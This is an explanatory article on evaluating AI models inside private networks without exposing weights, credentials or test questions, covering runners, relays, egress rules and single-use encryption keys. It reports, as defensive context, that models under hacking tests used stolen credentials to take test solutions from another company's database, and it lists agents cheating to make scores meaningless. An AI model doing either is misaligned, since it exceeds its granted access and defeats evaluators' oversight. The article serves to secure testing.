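# Running model evaluations inside private networks without exposing weights or credentials

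## What must stay secret in a model test, and from whom

In a model evaluation, a tester gives an artificial intelligence model questions or tasks, records its outputs and scores them. Developers test their own models throughout development, and outside organisations, including government institutes and non-profit research groups, increasingly test them too. In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document promising voluntary steps that included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

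In an outside test, the company with the model and the testers each hold something the other is not supposed to get. The company guards its model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. The testers guard their questions, because a model trained on them can score well without having the ability they measure. Writing for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare such a model to a student who has peeked at the exam paper. They write that, previously, either the evaluator handed over the prompts or the provider handed over the weights.

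### The parties and what each one holds

Suppose a hospital group has trained a language model on its own clinical notes and runs it on servers in its own data centre, where doctors use it to check prescriptions. An outside evaluator has written 400 questions about doses and drug interactions, including some trick questions. The hospital group will not send the weights out because language models memorise parts of their training data, which in this case were patients' records. The evaluator wants to use the same questions to test other hospitals' models next year, so it does not want the hospital's staff to read them.

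The hospital group is the model owner, which holds the weights and wants them kept private. The host operator administers the machine that runs the test. Here that is the hospital group's IT department, but elsewhere it may be a cloud company. An administrator can ordinarily read whatever a machine is working on, so when the owner is also the host operator, the owner can read it too. There may also be a software supplier, which wrote the program that sends the questions or the one that serves the model. The model becomes a party of sorts when it acts as an agent, meaning it can run code, open files or call other services instead of only returning text.

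Weights are the most expensive item on the owner's side. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the training cost of the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. The inference code, which loads the weights and turns a prompt into an answer, can reveal the model's internal design. The owner also has credentials to protect, secrets such as API keys that let software use a model or another service. (An API, or application programming interface, is the address at which one program sends requests to another.)

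The evaluator holds the prompts, the answer keys and often a marking method it wants to keep private. Bucknall and colleagues illustrate the need to protect the method with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and behaved differently during it. They note that an AI developer would not need such software, because developers usually know when a test is taking place and control the system throughout. The test also produces transcripts and scores. The transcripts contain the prompts as well as the model's answers, so they need the same protection as the prompts. Scores can be sensitive too, so somebody has to decide who receives them and in how much detail.

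Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict with sets. Let Pₘ be the information that the model owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and Rₑ the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. Pₑ and Rₘ are the same with the roles exchanged. There is a privacy problem if either Pₘ ∩ Rₑ or Pₑ ∩ Rₘ is nonempty, meaning that one party needs something the other wants to hide. If both are nonempty, the problem is mutual. Owners also want assurance that an evaluator is keeping within agreed bounds. The hospital group doesn't need to read the evaluator's secret questions for the test itself, but it would like to know that nobody is extracting patient records from its model. The obvious way to check is to read the prompts, which contain those questions.

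### Four places to run the test

Most outside tests today go through the owner's API. The evaluator's software sends each prompt to a machine that the owner runs and gets an answer back. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this black-box access, meaning that the evaluator sees the model's outputs but not its interior. Some evaluators also receive log-probabilities, the model's numerical confidence in each possible next word. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator could use these to work out the model's size and architecture. The owner receives every prompt in readable form. If the evaluator marks the answers on its own systems, the owner does not receive the answer key, but the hospital's pharmacists could write one from the 400 dosing questions.

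Model owners usually address this worry with a contract and a promise not to log prompts. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists non-logging guarantees as one way to protect a test's integrity, and Isaac and colleagues say that such safeguards have long kept outside prompts confidential. Bucknall and colleagues reply that it is unclear whether an evaluator could verify that an owner follows its own policy. For this reason, some benchmark makers withhold part of their test material. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and withheld the fully private one.

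It is harder to say how often promises fail. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in the training of roughly half of 31 models. This shows that contamination is common, but not that the leaks came from prompts evaluators sent through an API. The main argument against the API is that evaluators cannot check some things, such as which version of the model is answering. Millet makes this point in *How to Prevent Cheating in AI Tests*, writing on behalf of a company that sells a technical remedy.

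The test can instead run on the evaluator's machines. The owner sends a copy of the weights and the code to run them, so the evaluator sees both, and the owner learns only what the evaluator reports about the prompts. The evaluator can also examine the model's internal activity while it answers, which an ordinary API does not allow. This is the natural method for open-weight models, which anyone can download. It rarely happens with proprietary ones, and Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received readable frontier weights to protect a benchmark. Keeping the test data with the tester is still an attractive principle, and NIST (2026), the American standards institute, has built a programme on it, with volunteer testing on blind data in a sequestered testbed. The hospital group cannot send out a copy, because anyone who worked on the weights long enough might recover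 fragments of patients' notes.

For a test inside the owner's network, the evaluator supplies a runner, which is evaluation software that the hospital group installs where it can reach the model. The runner sends the prompts, collects the answers and reports to a control plane, the outside service that gives it instructions and receives its results. The weights stay inside the network, and the model's API key can too. The evaluator sees only what the owner allows out, which might be full transcripts or just a single score.

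But the hospital group's administrators can read the runner's memory and disks, so by itself this arrangement hides the questions no better than an API would. Trask and colleagues distinguish privacy, the risk that a host sees the data, from veracity, the risk that a host pretends to run the requested program but runs another and sends back false results. The evaluator faces both risks when the tested party administers the machine.

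Some evaluators want to go further and place their staff inside the company that owns the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) asks for access equivalent to an employee's, arguing that tests of a finished model shortly before release miss problems that arise earlier in development. This access would give evaluators a much fuller view of the model and the company, but it would presumably do little to keep the test questions secret, because they would be stored on the owner's systems.

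That leaves an environment that neither side controls, which can be an organisation or a machine. Bucknall and colleagues consider a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each party only what it should know. This needs no new technology, but the owner has to cede some control, and both sides have to find an intermediary they trust. The machine option is an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is isolated by hardware so that the host operator should be unable to read its memory. The chip encrypts that memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

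If the weights and prompts are brought together only inside an enclave, the evaluation can be double-blind, so that the evaluator does not see the weights and the model owner does not see the prompts. Trask and colleagues report a pilot that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and unreleased safety prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons. According to OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither prompts nor responses (*PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*).

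However, the enclave ran in Google's own cloud. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat an enclave, and in this pilot the cloud provider also owned the model. The claim that neither side controlled the enclave was therefore true only to the extent that the hardware kept Google's administrators out.

Hospitals already have a version of this in MedPerf, which IT Brief New Zealand describes as a platform that runs outside developers' medical models on hospitals' patient data inside enclaves. The enclaves keep the data hidden from the developers and the model's code hidden from the hospitals. In the running example the roles are reversed, because the hospital group owns the model and the outsider brings the confidential data.

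### Who could reach which asset

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to identify seven risks of outside testing: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, safety bypass, accidental exposure, credential compromise and access persistence. The last two deserve attention in any set-up with a runner, because anyone who holds a stolen key can use it and a login left open by mistake still works long after the test has ended. Most of the seven risks threaten the model owner, which is consistent with Bucknall and colleagues' complaint that proposals for secure testing rarely consider the evaluator's privacy.

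The following breakdown shows which of both sides' assets are exposed to each adversary in the hospital case. It assumes that the runner is inside the hospital group's network, marking happens on the same machine, and there is no enclave.

| Adversary | Weights and inference code | API keys | Prompts and answer keys | Transcripts and scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network eavesdropper | Out of reach while they stay on the server | Any that travel unencrypted | Any that travel unencrypted | Any that travel unencrypted; can also resend recorded messages |
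| Thief of stored files | Yes, if the disk is unencrypted | Yes, if settings files or logs contain them | Yes, if the runner saves them | Yes, from logs and backups |
| Dishonest administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes, from memory during the run | Yes, and can alter them |
| Dishonest evaluator | Clues from the model's outputs; more if the runner can open other files | Any that the runner handles | Already holds them | Whatever the owner lets out; can misreport it |
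| Dishonest model owner | Already holds them; can swap in another version | Already holds its own | Yes | Yes, and can withhold or alter them |
| Compromised software | Yes, if the flaw is in the program that serves the model | Any that the program handles | Yes, if they pass through the program | Yes, and can alter them |
| Misbehaving agent | Only if its tools reach the files | Any within reach of its tools | Receives the prompts anyway; answer keys if its tools reach them | Can make the score meaningless by cheating |

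The risks in these rows are not equally likely. Charnock and colleagues think an evaluator is unlikely to leak information deliberately, but they also worry about inadvertent leaks, in which people who review several companies' models carry what they learned from one to the next. UK AISI's precautions are consistent with these concerns. It keeps a list of names for each group of staff with access, and it gives each company and each pre-release test its own code name.

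Evidence about owners is mostly indirect. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that tested 27 private variants of its model on a public leaderboard and published only the best scorer, but this is selective reporting and involves no stolen questions. Millet observes that many prompts that once broke through models' safeguards now fail but work again after slight rewording, as if developers had patched the known cases without fixing the underlying weakness. The pattern is suggestive, but any developer that trains on published attacks might produce it in good faith. An evaluator has reason to hide its questions even from a hospital group it considers honest, because a log file could accidentally end up in next year's training data and spoil them.

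Compromised software is a difficult threat because an enclave depends on many layers of it, from the firmware through the operating system to the test application. Trask and colleagues warn that a vulnerability in any one layer can undo the protection. The agent being tested can also misbehave. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models under test for hacking ability had used stolen credentials and taken the test's solutions from the production database of another company, Hugging Face. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, and it did not contain the solutions. Keeping the answer key off the hospital's servers therefore removes the easiest route to it, but perhaps not the only one.

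### The cryptography in plain words

Symmetric encryption uses the same key, here called the data key, to encrypt and decrypt. It is fast, so it suits large files such as a test set or a set of weights, but the data key must reach the right recipient and nobody else. Public-key encryption solves this by giving the recipient a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which alone can decrypt it. Because public-key encryption is slow, people combine the two. The evaluator encrypts the 400 questions with a data key, then encrypts that short key with the recipient's public key, a step known as key wrapping. The hospital's IT department can read the questions if the evaluator wraps the key for the department, but should not be able to if the recipient's private key exists only inside an enclave.

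A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file to match it. The hospital group could give the evaluator a hash of its weights before the test, and an inspector could later check that the model on the wards has the same hash, without the evaluator seeing the weights. A matching hash would not prove that those weights produced the test answers.

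A digital signature uses a key pair the other way round. The sender computes the signature from the message's hash with a private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. A signature shows the message's origin and integrity but not whether its contents are true, so the hospital group could validly sign a false score.

A signature also doesn't show when somebody sent the message. Early garage door remotes sent the same code at every press, so a thief with a radio could record the code from the street and replay it later to open the door. Encrypting the code would not have helped, because the thief could have replayed the encrypted version without understanding it.

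In a replay attack, someone resends a valid old message to obtain something a second time. In the hospital test, a dishonest administrator might record the runner's signed request for the data key and send it again the next day, to rehearse the model on the questions until it passed. Or the owner might submit last year's good result for this year's model. The standard defence is a nonce, a value used once. The evaluator's key service issues a fresh random number, the runner has to include it in the signed request, and the service refuses any request with an old number or none. The keys can also be single-use, meaning that the parties refuse or destroy them after one run.

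This kind of encryption protects against eavesdroppers and people who steal stored files, provided the keys are kept elsewhere. It does not stop the administrator, who can read the question from the machine's memory because an ordinary model can only answer it in plain text. An enclave protects that memory, but a remote evaluator still needs evidence that the enclave exists and contains the agreed program. Attestation provides this evidence through a signed hardware report stating which software the enclave has loaded. The chip signs hashes of that software with a key that nobody should be able to extract, as *Attestable Audits* (2025) explains. Each side compares the hashes with the ones it expects before releasing any secret.

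A nonce in the report shows that the report is fresh. The evaluator must also trust whoever vouches for the signature, normally the chip's manufacturer. In the Gemini pilot, Google's services signed and verified the report, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required the evaluators to trust Google more.

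## Running the tests inside the owner's network and sending out only results

The hospital group's simplest option is to leave the model where it is and install the evaluator's runner beside it, so that perhaps only a score leaves the network.

The case for running the tests inside the owner's network is strong, mostly because it requires little that is new. The weights never move, so nobody has to encrypt them for transfer, confirm that a borrowed copy has been deleted or trust another organisation's servers. The hospital group already has firewalls, access lists and audit logs, and its staff know how to use them on a program they don't fully trust. The runner needs no special hardware because it only sends and collects text, and an administrator can switch it off if it behaves oddly.

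Some commercial testers instead call the model from their own cloud. Check Point's *Networking* describes one such service, which needs a target that is reachable from the public internet. For a private model, the company suggests a public hostname, a copy of the system with its own public endpoint, or a small forwarding server in front of the original. The hospital group would have to open a port for the test. It could admit only the service's network addresses, but Check Point warns that "IP allowlisting is not authentication", and other customers of its hosting company share those addresses.

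### Three ways to connect the runner

Vendors' documentation is useful here for showing how they mean their products to work. It is not evidence that the products are secure.

In the strictest setup, the machine with the runner has no outside connection. The evaluator packs the runner, the 400 questions, the answer key and any model needed for marking into files, and sends the hospital group a hash of each. The IT department checks the hashes, scans the files for malware and carries them in on a drive. The runner puts the questions to the model over the internal network, marks the answers and writes a report to disk. Someone at the hospital then reads the report and takes it out of the network. Assay, a small open-source testing tool, works similarly, but it marks recordings of earlier sessions, so it doesn't need a live model. The procedure is slow because if the runner crashes on question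 212, the IT department has to check, scan and carry in the repaired version too.

An outbound-only runner avoids most of those trips by getting its jobs from a control plane. Arthur's *Evals Engine Overview* describes the sequence. A user requests a test on the vendor's dashboard, and the control plane queues the job under the ID of that customer's runner. The runner checks for a waiting job several times a second. When it finds one, it runs the job locally and uploads the results. The control plane never opens a connection to the runner, so the hospital's firewall can keep blocking all inbound connections.

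The settings determine what leaves the network. Arthur's control plane normally keeps only aggregate figures and some metadata, but a customer can also permit jobs that show users the raw records, which then sit in a temporary store for 30 seconds. Somebody could copy a patient's note in that time, so the hospital group would want those jobs turned off. Braintrust's self-hosted product similarly keeps prompts, datasets and experiment records in the customer's own infrastructure, while the company hosts the web interface, the logins and metadata such as project names. By default, the customer's deployment also sends the company data on its health, processor use and billing.

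A relay requires less software inside the network but exposes more information. The hospital group installs a small forwarding program, and the test software stays in the vendor's cloud. Palo Alto Networks' *Network Channels* describes a design in which the forwarding program opens a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and carries messages both ways, and the vendor's server authenticates it. The testing service sends each request over this connection, the program passes it to the model's internal address, and the answer returns by the same route. Enkrypt AI does this over port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. If the connection drops, the test pauses for about ten minutes before it fails.

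Relay vendors correctly advertise that customers open no inbound ports, but this can mislead, because once the connection is up, an outside service can send requests to a machine inside the network at any time. A firewall that only checks which side opened the connection will let them through. Enkrypt AI lets customers list the internal hosts that its program may call, and the hospital group should do so in case somebody takes over the vendor's end. Every question and every full answer also passes through the vendor's cloud, so a relay does not send out only results. In Enkrypt AI's sample request, the access token for the internal model passes through that cloud too.

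The label "air-gapped" doesn't show which layout a product uses. Palo Alto Networks' *Secure AI Red Teaming with Network Channels* recommends the relay for customers with air-gapped systems, although the relay needs an outbound connection. Despite its title, Confident AI's *Set Up the Confident Agent in an Air-Gapped Environment* says that a network with no outbound access cannot reach the company's relay, so the customer has to host the whole platform instead.

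| Layout | What goes in | What comes out | Ports in the outer firewall | Who can change the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline runner | Runner, questions, answer key and marking model, as files | A report that staff can read first | None | The hospital group; the evaluator only by sending new files |
| Outbound-only runner | Job instructions, questions and updates | Scores and telemetry; raw records if the settings allow | Outbound only, usually 443 | The vendor writes updates and the hospital group installs them, unless it gives the vendor remote access |
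| Relay | Each question as the service asks it | Each full answer | Outbound only, usually 443 | The hospital group controls the forwarding program; the vendor can change the test software at any time |
| Hosted tester | Each question as the service asks it | Each full answer | Inbound, usually 443 | The vendor |

The last column is easy to overlook, but a runner that uploads an average today could upload every transcript after its next update. Braintrust releases one or two new versions a month, recommends installing each one, and encourages customers to let its staff connect remotely for repairs. For customers who don't want to run the software themselves, Braintrust deploys and upgrades everything inside the customer's cloud account. These are sensible ways to maintain a product, but each gives an outsider some control over a program that runs next to the model.

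### Restricting what the runner can do

Vendors often ship a runner as a container image, a package that holds the program and the libraries it needs. The vendor can sign the image's hash, and the hospital group's systems can refuse to start any image without a valid signature. The IT department should also request the image by its hash, because a vendor can attach an old name to a new image. Confident AI's instructions for moving its image into an isolated network use only the name, so a customer who follows them gets whatever version is current that day. The libraries should also be pinned, which means fixing their exact versions, ideally with hashes, as RAGnarok-AI's *Air-Gapped Deployment Guide* recommends for reproducibility. Somebody still has to judge whether the signed contents are acceptable, for instance by reading the source code and rebuilding the image from it.

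Pinning software versions conflicts with installing security updates promptly. Enkrypt AI tells customers to apply these updates quickly, especially to the kernel (the core of the operating system), because its program keeps a network connection open for long periods. A reasonable compromise is to update between tests, record the new hashes and freeze all the software during each test, so that both sides know which software produced the score.

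Under default-deny egress, a machine can send data only to listed destinations. *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, applies this rule on its agent-testing platform. The platform separates the trusted runner, which calls the model, from a sandbox, where the agent under test runs its commands. By default, the sandbox can reach only a name-lookup service and the other containers in the same test. A container that holds hidden tests can be cut off from the network entirely so that the agent cannot fetch the answers from it.

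METR doesn't restrict the runner's internet access, because the runner has to contact the model and install packages. That makes sense for an organisation that wrote its own runner. The hospital's runner came from outside, so the IT department has to restrict it as tightly as the sandbox.

The vendor Confident AI prefers that customers allow all outbound traffic on port 443, since its addresses can change. A compromised runner could then send patients' data to any web server. The company also supports a rule that allows outbound traffic only to its hostname, which is a much better choice for a hospital.

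Even a short list of permitted hosts leaves gaps. METR warns that code in a sandbox can still send data to a host on the list, for example by uploading it to a package index. For most permitted hosts, METR's proxy allows only requests that fetch something, but the web address in such a request can carry data out. METR's *Isolation Levels* adds that some model providers run tools such as web search on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules have no effect. METR therefore advises treating such a tool as a grant of network access.

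### Marking the answers locally

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark inside the network, because a few lines of code can compare letters. But many of the hospital questions need a reply of a sentence or two, and evaluators commonly give such answers to a second language model with marking instructions. If that model runs in someone else's cloud, a test that looks local sends every question and answer outside the network.

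Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* shows how easily this can happen. Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, always queries the model from the user's own machine. However, unless the user has an OpenAI key or a suitable login, it sends each prompt, response and set of marking criteria to Promptfoo's servers. With an OpenAI key, they go to OpenAI instead, so they still leave the hospital. Some of the tool's question generators work only through Promptfoo's servers, including the medical and pharmacy ones, which the hospital group would presumably want most. A setting disables much of the remote generation, but Promptfoo cautions that it is "not a network isolation guarantee" and that telemetry continues. The IT department would do better to block the traffic at the firewall and see what stops working.

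To mark answers locally, the evaluator can choose an open-weight model that the hospital group runs on its own hardware. Promptfoo lets users name their own grader and sells an edition with a dedicated runner for use behind a firewall. The local grader may be harsher or more lenient than the evaluator's usual one, in which case the hospital's score isn't comparable with anyone else's. The evaluator can check this by having both graders mark the same few hundred invented answers and comparing the results with a pharmacist's marks. The hospital's own model would be a poor choice of grader, because a model that gets a dose wrong will probably make the same mistake when marking.

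Logs can expose much of what this setup protects. Braintrust lets customers write masking functions that remove e-mail addresses, phone numbers and US social security numbers from inputs, outputs and metadata before the software logs them. Such rules catch data in a regular format but would miss a sentence about the retired judge on ward 6 with a rare clotting disorder, so free text should stay inside the network unless a person has read it first. Masking should also happen after grading, since a careless rule about numbers could delete a dose. The evaluator, in turn, wants to keep its questions out of the hospital's logs, including crash reports and debugging output, which are easy to forget. A log's address can also be sensitive. Enkrypt AI warns customers not to paste the address of its live log stream into a ticket or shared notebook, because it contains their API key.

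### What the evaluator gives up

Nearly all of these measures protect the hospital group, whose administrators can still read the evaluator's questions. Bucknall and colleagues object to earlier proposals for secure auditing for the same reason. One proposal would give auditors deep access to a model while its parameters stay on the developer's servers, which in their view necessarily raises doubts about the test's integrity. Another would have the owner read and approve all of the auditor's code.

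The objection applies most strongly to an offline runner with local marking, the layout that protects the owner best. The questions, answer key and marking instructions are all on the hospital's machines, where an administrator can copy them without the evaluator finding out. With a relay, the hospital's administrators can read each question as it arrives, but the answer key stays in the vendor's cloud.

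Bucknall and colleagues point out that tests in fields such as cybersecurity may contain dangerous information, so a leak could affect national security as well as spoil scores. They also think evaluators are badly placed to demand better terms, because outside testing is mostly voluntary and an owner that dislikes an evaluator's conditions can refuse to take part. A badly drafted law requiring owners to accept tests might shift the advantage to evaluators and put the model's security at risk instead.

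### Whether contracts and trusted evaluators are enough

People usually reply that a no-logging contract is enough, because the hospital group would face a lawsuit and embarrassment if it broke its promise. Some AI developers already offer certain customers "zero data retention", though Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether outside evaluators get the same terms. Confidentiality rules are also well established in other kinds of testing. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, give the example of the SAT, the American college entrance test, whose organisers rely on supervised exam rooms and a ban on disclosing questions. They add that the SAT's questions are easier to protect. A test-taker remembers a few questions at most, whereas a test through an API reveals the full text of every one.

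The value of keeping tests secret is also open to doubt. Bucknall and colleagues concede that owners often know best how to test their own models. They quote Anthropic, which wrote in 2023 that it could have helped the organisation now called METR find more problems in one of its models if it had known more about the audit method. Secret tests also get less checking. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, from a well-known set of 500 programming tasks, that its o3 model did not reliably solve. The audit found faulty tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement, were broken too. If the answer key to one of the evaluator's trick questions gives the wrong dose, the hospital's pharmacists might immediately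 spot an error that the evaluator might miss for years.

This is a good argument for having someone check the questions, but the evaluator could hire its own pharmacists to do it instead of relying on the owner. Truong and colleagues propose publishing what a test measures and how it works while keeping the questions private. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vet evaluators.

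Evaluators embedded in the owner's company would make a contract easier to enforce. They could check the logging settings and ask who has opened which files. But they would need to know the owner's systems very well to find a copy that somebody wanted to hide.

How far a promise can be trusted depends partly on how often test questions leak and how much a leak matters. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment on four openly available base models, which have not yet been turned into assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their reference solutions, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks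 fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four. A DeepSeek model lost only 1.5 points, so contamination on this scale is avoidable.

A model can benefit from leaked test material without reciting it. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 groups of small programming tasks. The right answers in each group depended on an arbitrary fact that no model could work out. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared them on the same tasks. Knowing the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. Rewording the tasks barely changed the gain, so paraphrasing leaked questions does not make them safe to use. But the training repeated each record 32 times, so one stray log file would probably have a smaller effect.

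None of this shows that owners break their contracts. HumanEval, GSM8K and the problems in SWE-bench Verified have been on the internet for years, and every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified. The closest case to a private leak involves Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. On 9 of 63 tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, its output while solving the task included rules that appear only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. "Hidden" here means hidden from the model during the evaluation, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does not establish how the rules reached the model.

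A contract is hard to enforce. *M-GATE* (2026), which introduces a translation benchmark with a private test set, lists promises not to train on test data among the proposed remedies, but notes that contamination can only sometimes be detected and can never be undone. Suppose the evaluator uses 200 of its questions this year and holds back another 200. Next year it gives the hospital's new model all 400, to see whether the model does better on the old ones. If the model normally gets about 80% right, chance can produce a gap of nearly 8 percentage points between two sets of 200. An advantage of the size that Singh measured would often be too small to distinguish from chance. A larger gap would be suspicious, but it wouldn't show who had copied what.

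A contract is reasonable when the owner has little to gain from cheating and the questions are easy to replace. The hospital group probably meets the first condition, since it wants to find dosing errors before they kill patients. It doesn't meet the second, because the evaluator needs the same questions for other hospitals. An evaluator that has only a contract to rely on should give each owner a different part of its question bank and not reuse that part.

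## Encrypting the tests under keys that work for one run

Besides signing a contract, the evaluator can encrypt its questions and control who gets the key and when. In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) made an early proposal with the more modest aim of protecting test sets from crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk for training data. They advised researchers to publish a test set in a password-protected archive with the password beside it, so that anyone could open the file easily but a crawler would collect only scrambled bytes. They warned that compression without a password is not enough, because some crawlers unpack files automatically. They also recommended a licence that forbids adapted versions, so that nobody could lawfully repost the questions in readable form.

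A published password doesn't stop a developer who wants to cheat. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that everyone involved values clean test data. *BetterBench* (2024) sets out criteria for a good benchmark. Benchmark makers can meet one of them by encrypting their test files and publishing the key, or by adding a canary string, a unique marker that helps developers filter the files out of their training data.

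Jacovi and colleagues gave stricter advice for closed models, because a question is no longer unseen once an evaluator sends it to someone else's API. They told evaluators to send nothing until the API's owner offers a way to exclude test data from training. They advised evaluators who couldn't wait to use cheaper, "single-use" questions and accept a less reliable estimate.

The evaluator in the hospital case needs to keep the key secret and deliver it to one machine for one test. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that encrypted benchmarks depend on strong key management and are vulnerable if the private key leaks. Most of the work is therefore in managing the key, since any modern cipher can encrypt 400 questions.

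### One run, step by step

No evaluation service appears to have published a complete scheme for single-use test keys, but an evaluator could assemble one from standard parts. For the dosing questions it might go like this:

1. **Enrol.** When the IT department installs the runner, the runner generates a permanent signing key pair. The evaluator records the public key after confirming it with the hospital group by phone.
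2. **Encrypt.** For each run, the evaluator generates a fresh data key and encrypts the questions and answer key with it. The hospital group can download the encrypted file at any time.
3. **Request.** The runner creates a temporary key pair. It then signs a request that contains the run number, the time, a nonce, a hash of its own software and the temporary public key.
4. **Check.** The evaluator's key service verifies the signature and compares the software hash with the approved version. It refuses an old request or a nonce that it has seen before, records the new nonce and marks the run as started.
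5. **Wrap.** The service encrypts the data key so that only the temporary private key can recover it, and signs the reply.
6. **Decrypt.** The runner recovers the data key and decrypts the questions in memory, without writing them to disk.
7. **Erase.** After the last question, the runner overwrites the data key, the temporary private key and the questions.
8. **Accept one result.** The runner signs its result together with the run number. The service accepts the first valid result for that run and refuses any other.

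The service can wrap the data key using the method specified in *Hybrid Public Key Encryption* (Barnes, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard. It uses the runner's temporary public key to compute a random shared secret and a short value called an encapsulation. It derives an encryption key from the secret, encrypts the data key with that key, and sends the runner the encrypted data key and the encapsulation. The runner uses its temporary private key to recover the same secret from the encapsulation. The draft would replace a 2022 specification already used in encrypted messaging and other internet protocols.

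### What goes wrong if a step is missing

Without enrolment, the key service can't distinguish the hospital group's runner from any other program that sends a well-formed request, so anyone who learned the service's address could ask for the questions. The phone call prevents a stranger from enrolling first under the hospital group's name.

If the evaluator encrypted every hospital's file with the same data key, any hospital that leaked the key would expose all the files. If the evaluator also reused the key each year, a hospital that kept last year's key could read this year's questions before the test began.

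The runner uses a temporary key pair for decryption to protect earlier runs from later key theft. If it used a permanent pair, someone who stole the private key in three years' time could open every wrapped key they had recorded in the meantime. Barnes and colleagues state that their method gives no protection in this case, because the recipient uses only long-term secrets. If the runner erases the temporary private key an hour after creating it, nobody can steal it after that. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré use fresh keys for every session in their prototype for private chats with a cloud model, so that past conversations stay private if a long-term key leaks.

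The signature has to cover the temporary public key. The runner signs the request R = (run number, time, nonce, H(software), pk), where H is a hash function and pk is the temporary public key. If the signature didn't cover pk, someone on the network between the runner and the service could replace pk with their own public key. The signature would still be valid, so the service would wrap the data key for the attacker.

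The run number prevents a request for one test from unlocking another. Without it, the hospital group could use a valid request for a rehearsal with five sample questions to unlock the real 400. The software hash detects a runner that someone forgot to update, but a dishonest administrator can alter the runner and have it report the approved hash anyway. A hash must be backed by hardware to count as evidence. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes such a scheme, in which a protected workload must answer a single-use challenge to obtain a key.

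The nonce protects the evaluator's records from replayed requests. An outsider who records the runner's request and sends it again can't unwrap the data key that comes back, because they don't have the temporary private key. But without the nonce, the service might count a second run, use up the hospital group's allowance or release another set of questions. The nonce doesn't stop an administrator, who controls the runner and can have it sign a new request with a new nonce. Only marking the run number as used stops that, so the service has to record both the nonce and the used run number.

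The service signs its reply because anyone who sees the temporary public key can encrypt a message to it. Without the signature, an impostor could send the runner its own key and file, with prompts written to extract patients' records from the model. TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, also helps. Its purpose, according to Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, is to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery. However, TLS protects a message only as far as the machine that decrypts the connection, which in a large organisation may be a proxy that inspects all outgoing traffic. Such a proxy can't read the data key, because the key is wrapped.

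Erasure limits what a thief can find on a stolen disk or in a backup. Erasing everything is difficult because the operating system may have moved part of the runner's memory to disk, and a crash report may contain the questions. The evaluator can't verify from outside that the runner erased anything.

If the service accepted several results, the owner could repeat the test and submit the best score. The owner could also read the questions and retrain the model before running the test. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes that organisers freeze every entry before they reveal any task, which would prevent this retraining. The hospital group could likewise send a hash of its weights with the request, although proving that those weights produced the answers is a separate problem.

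Cruz and Aji also want organisers to publish a hash of the encrypted test archive, so that outsiders can check that nobody changed the test afterwards. This protects the hospital group against an evaluator that swaps in harder questions for a model it dislikes. However, common ciphers are not "key-committing", as Barnes and colleagues note of the ones in their draft, so a skilled and dishonest evaluator could prepare one file that decrypts to different contents under two different keys. The evaluator can rule this out by also publishing a hash of the data key.

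*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes using a key that exists for one session to sign a model's scores, together with hashes of the input and output and a timestamp from an outside authority. TikTok describes a similar signed result in ManaTEE, its tool for evaluating models inside enclaves. That result includes a nonce and hashes of the model and the test script. Both designs create the signature inside an enclave, but the hospital group uses an ordinary server, where an administrator can make the runner sign a false score.

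### The closest thing on the market

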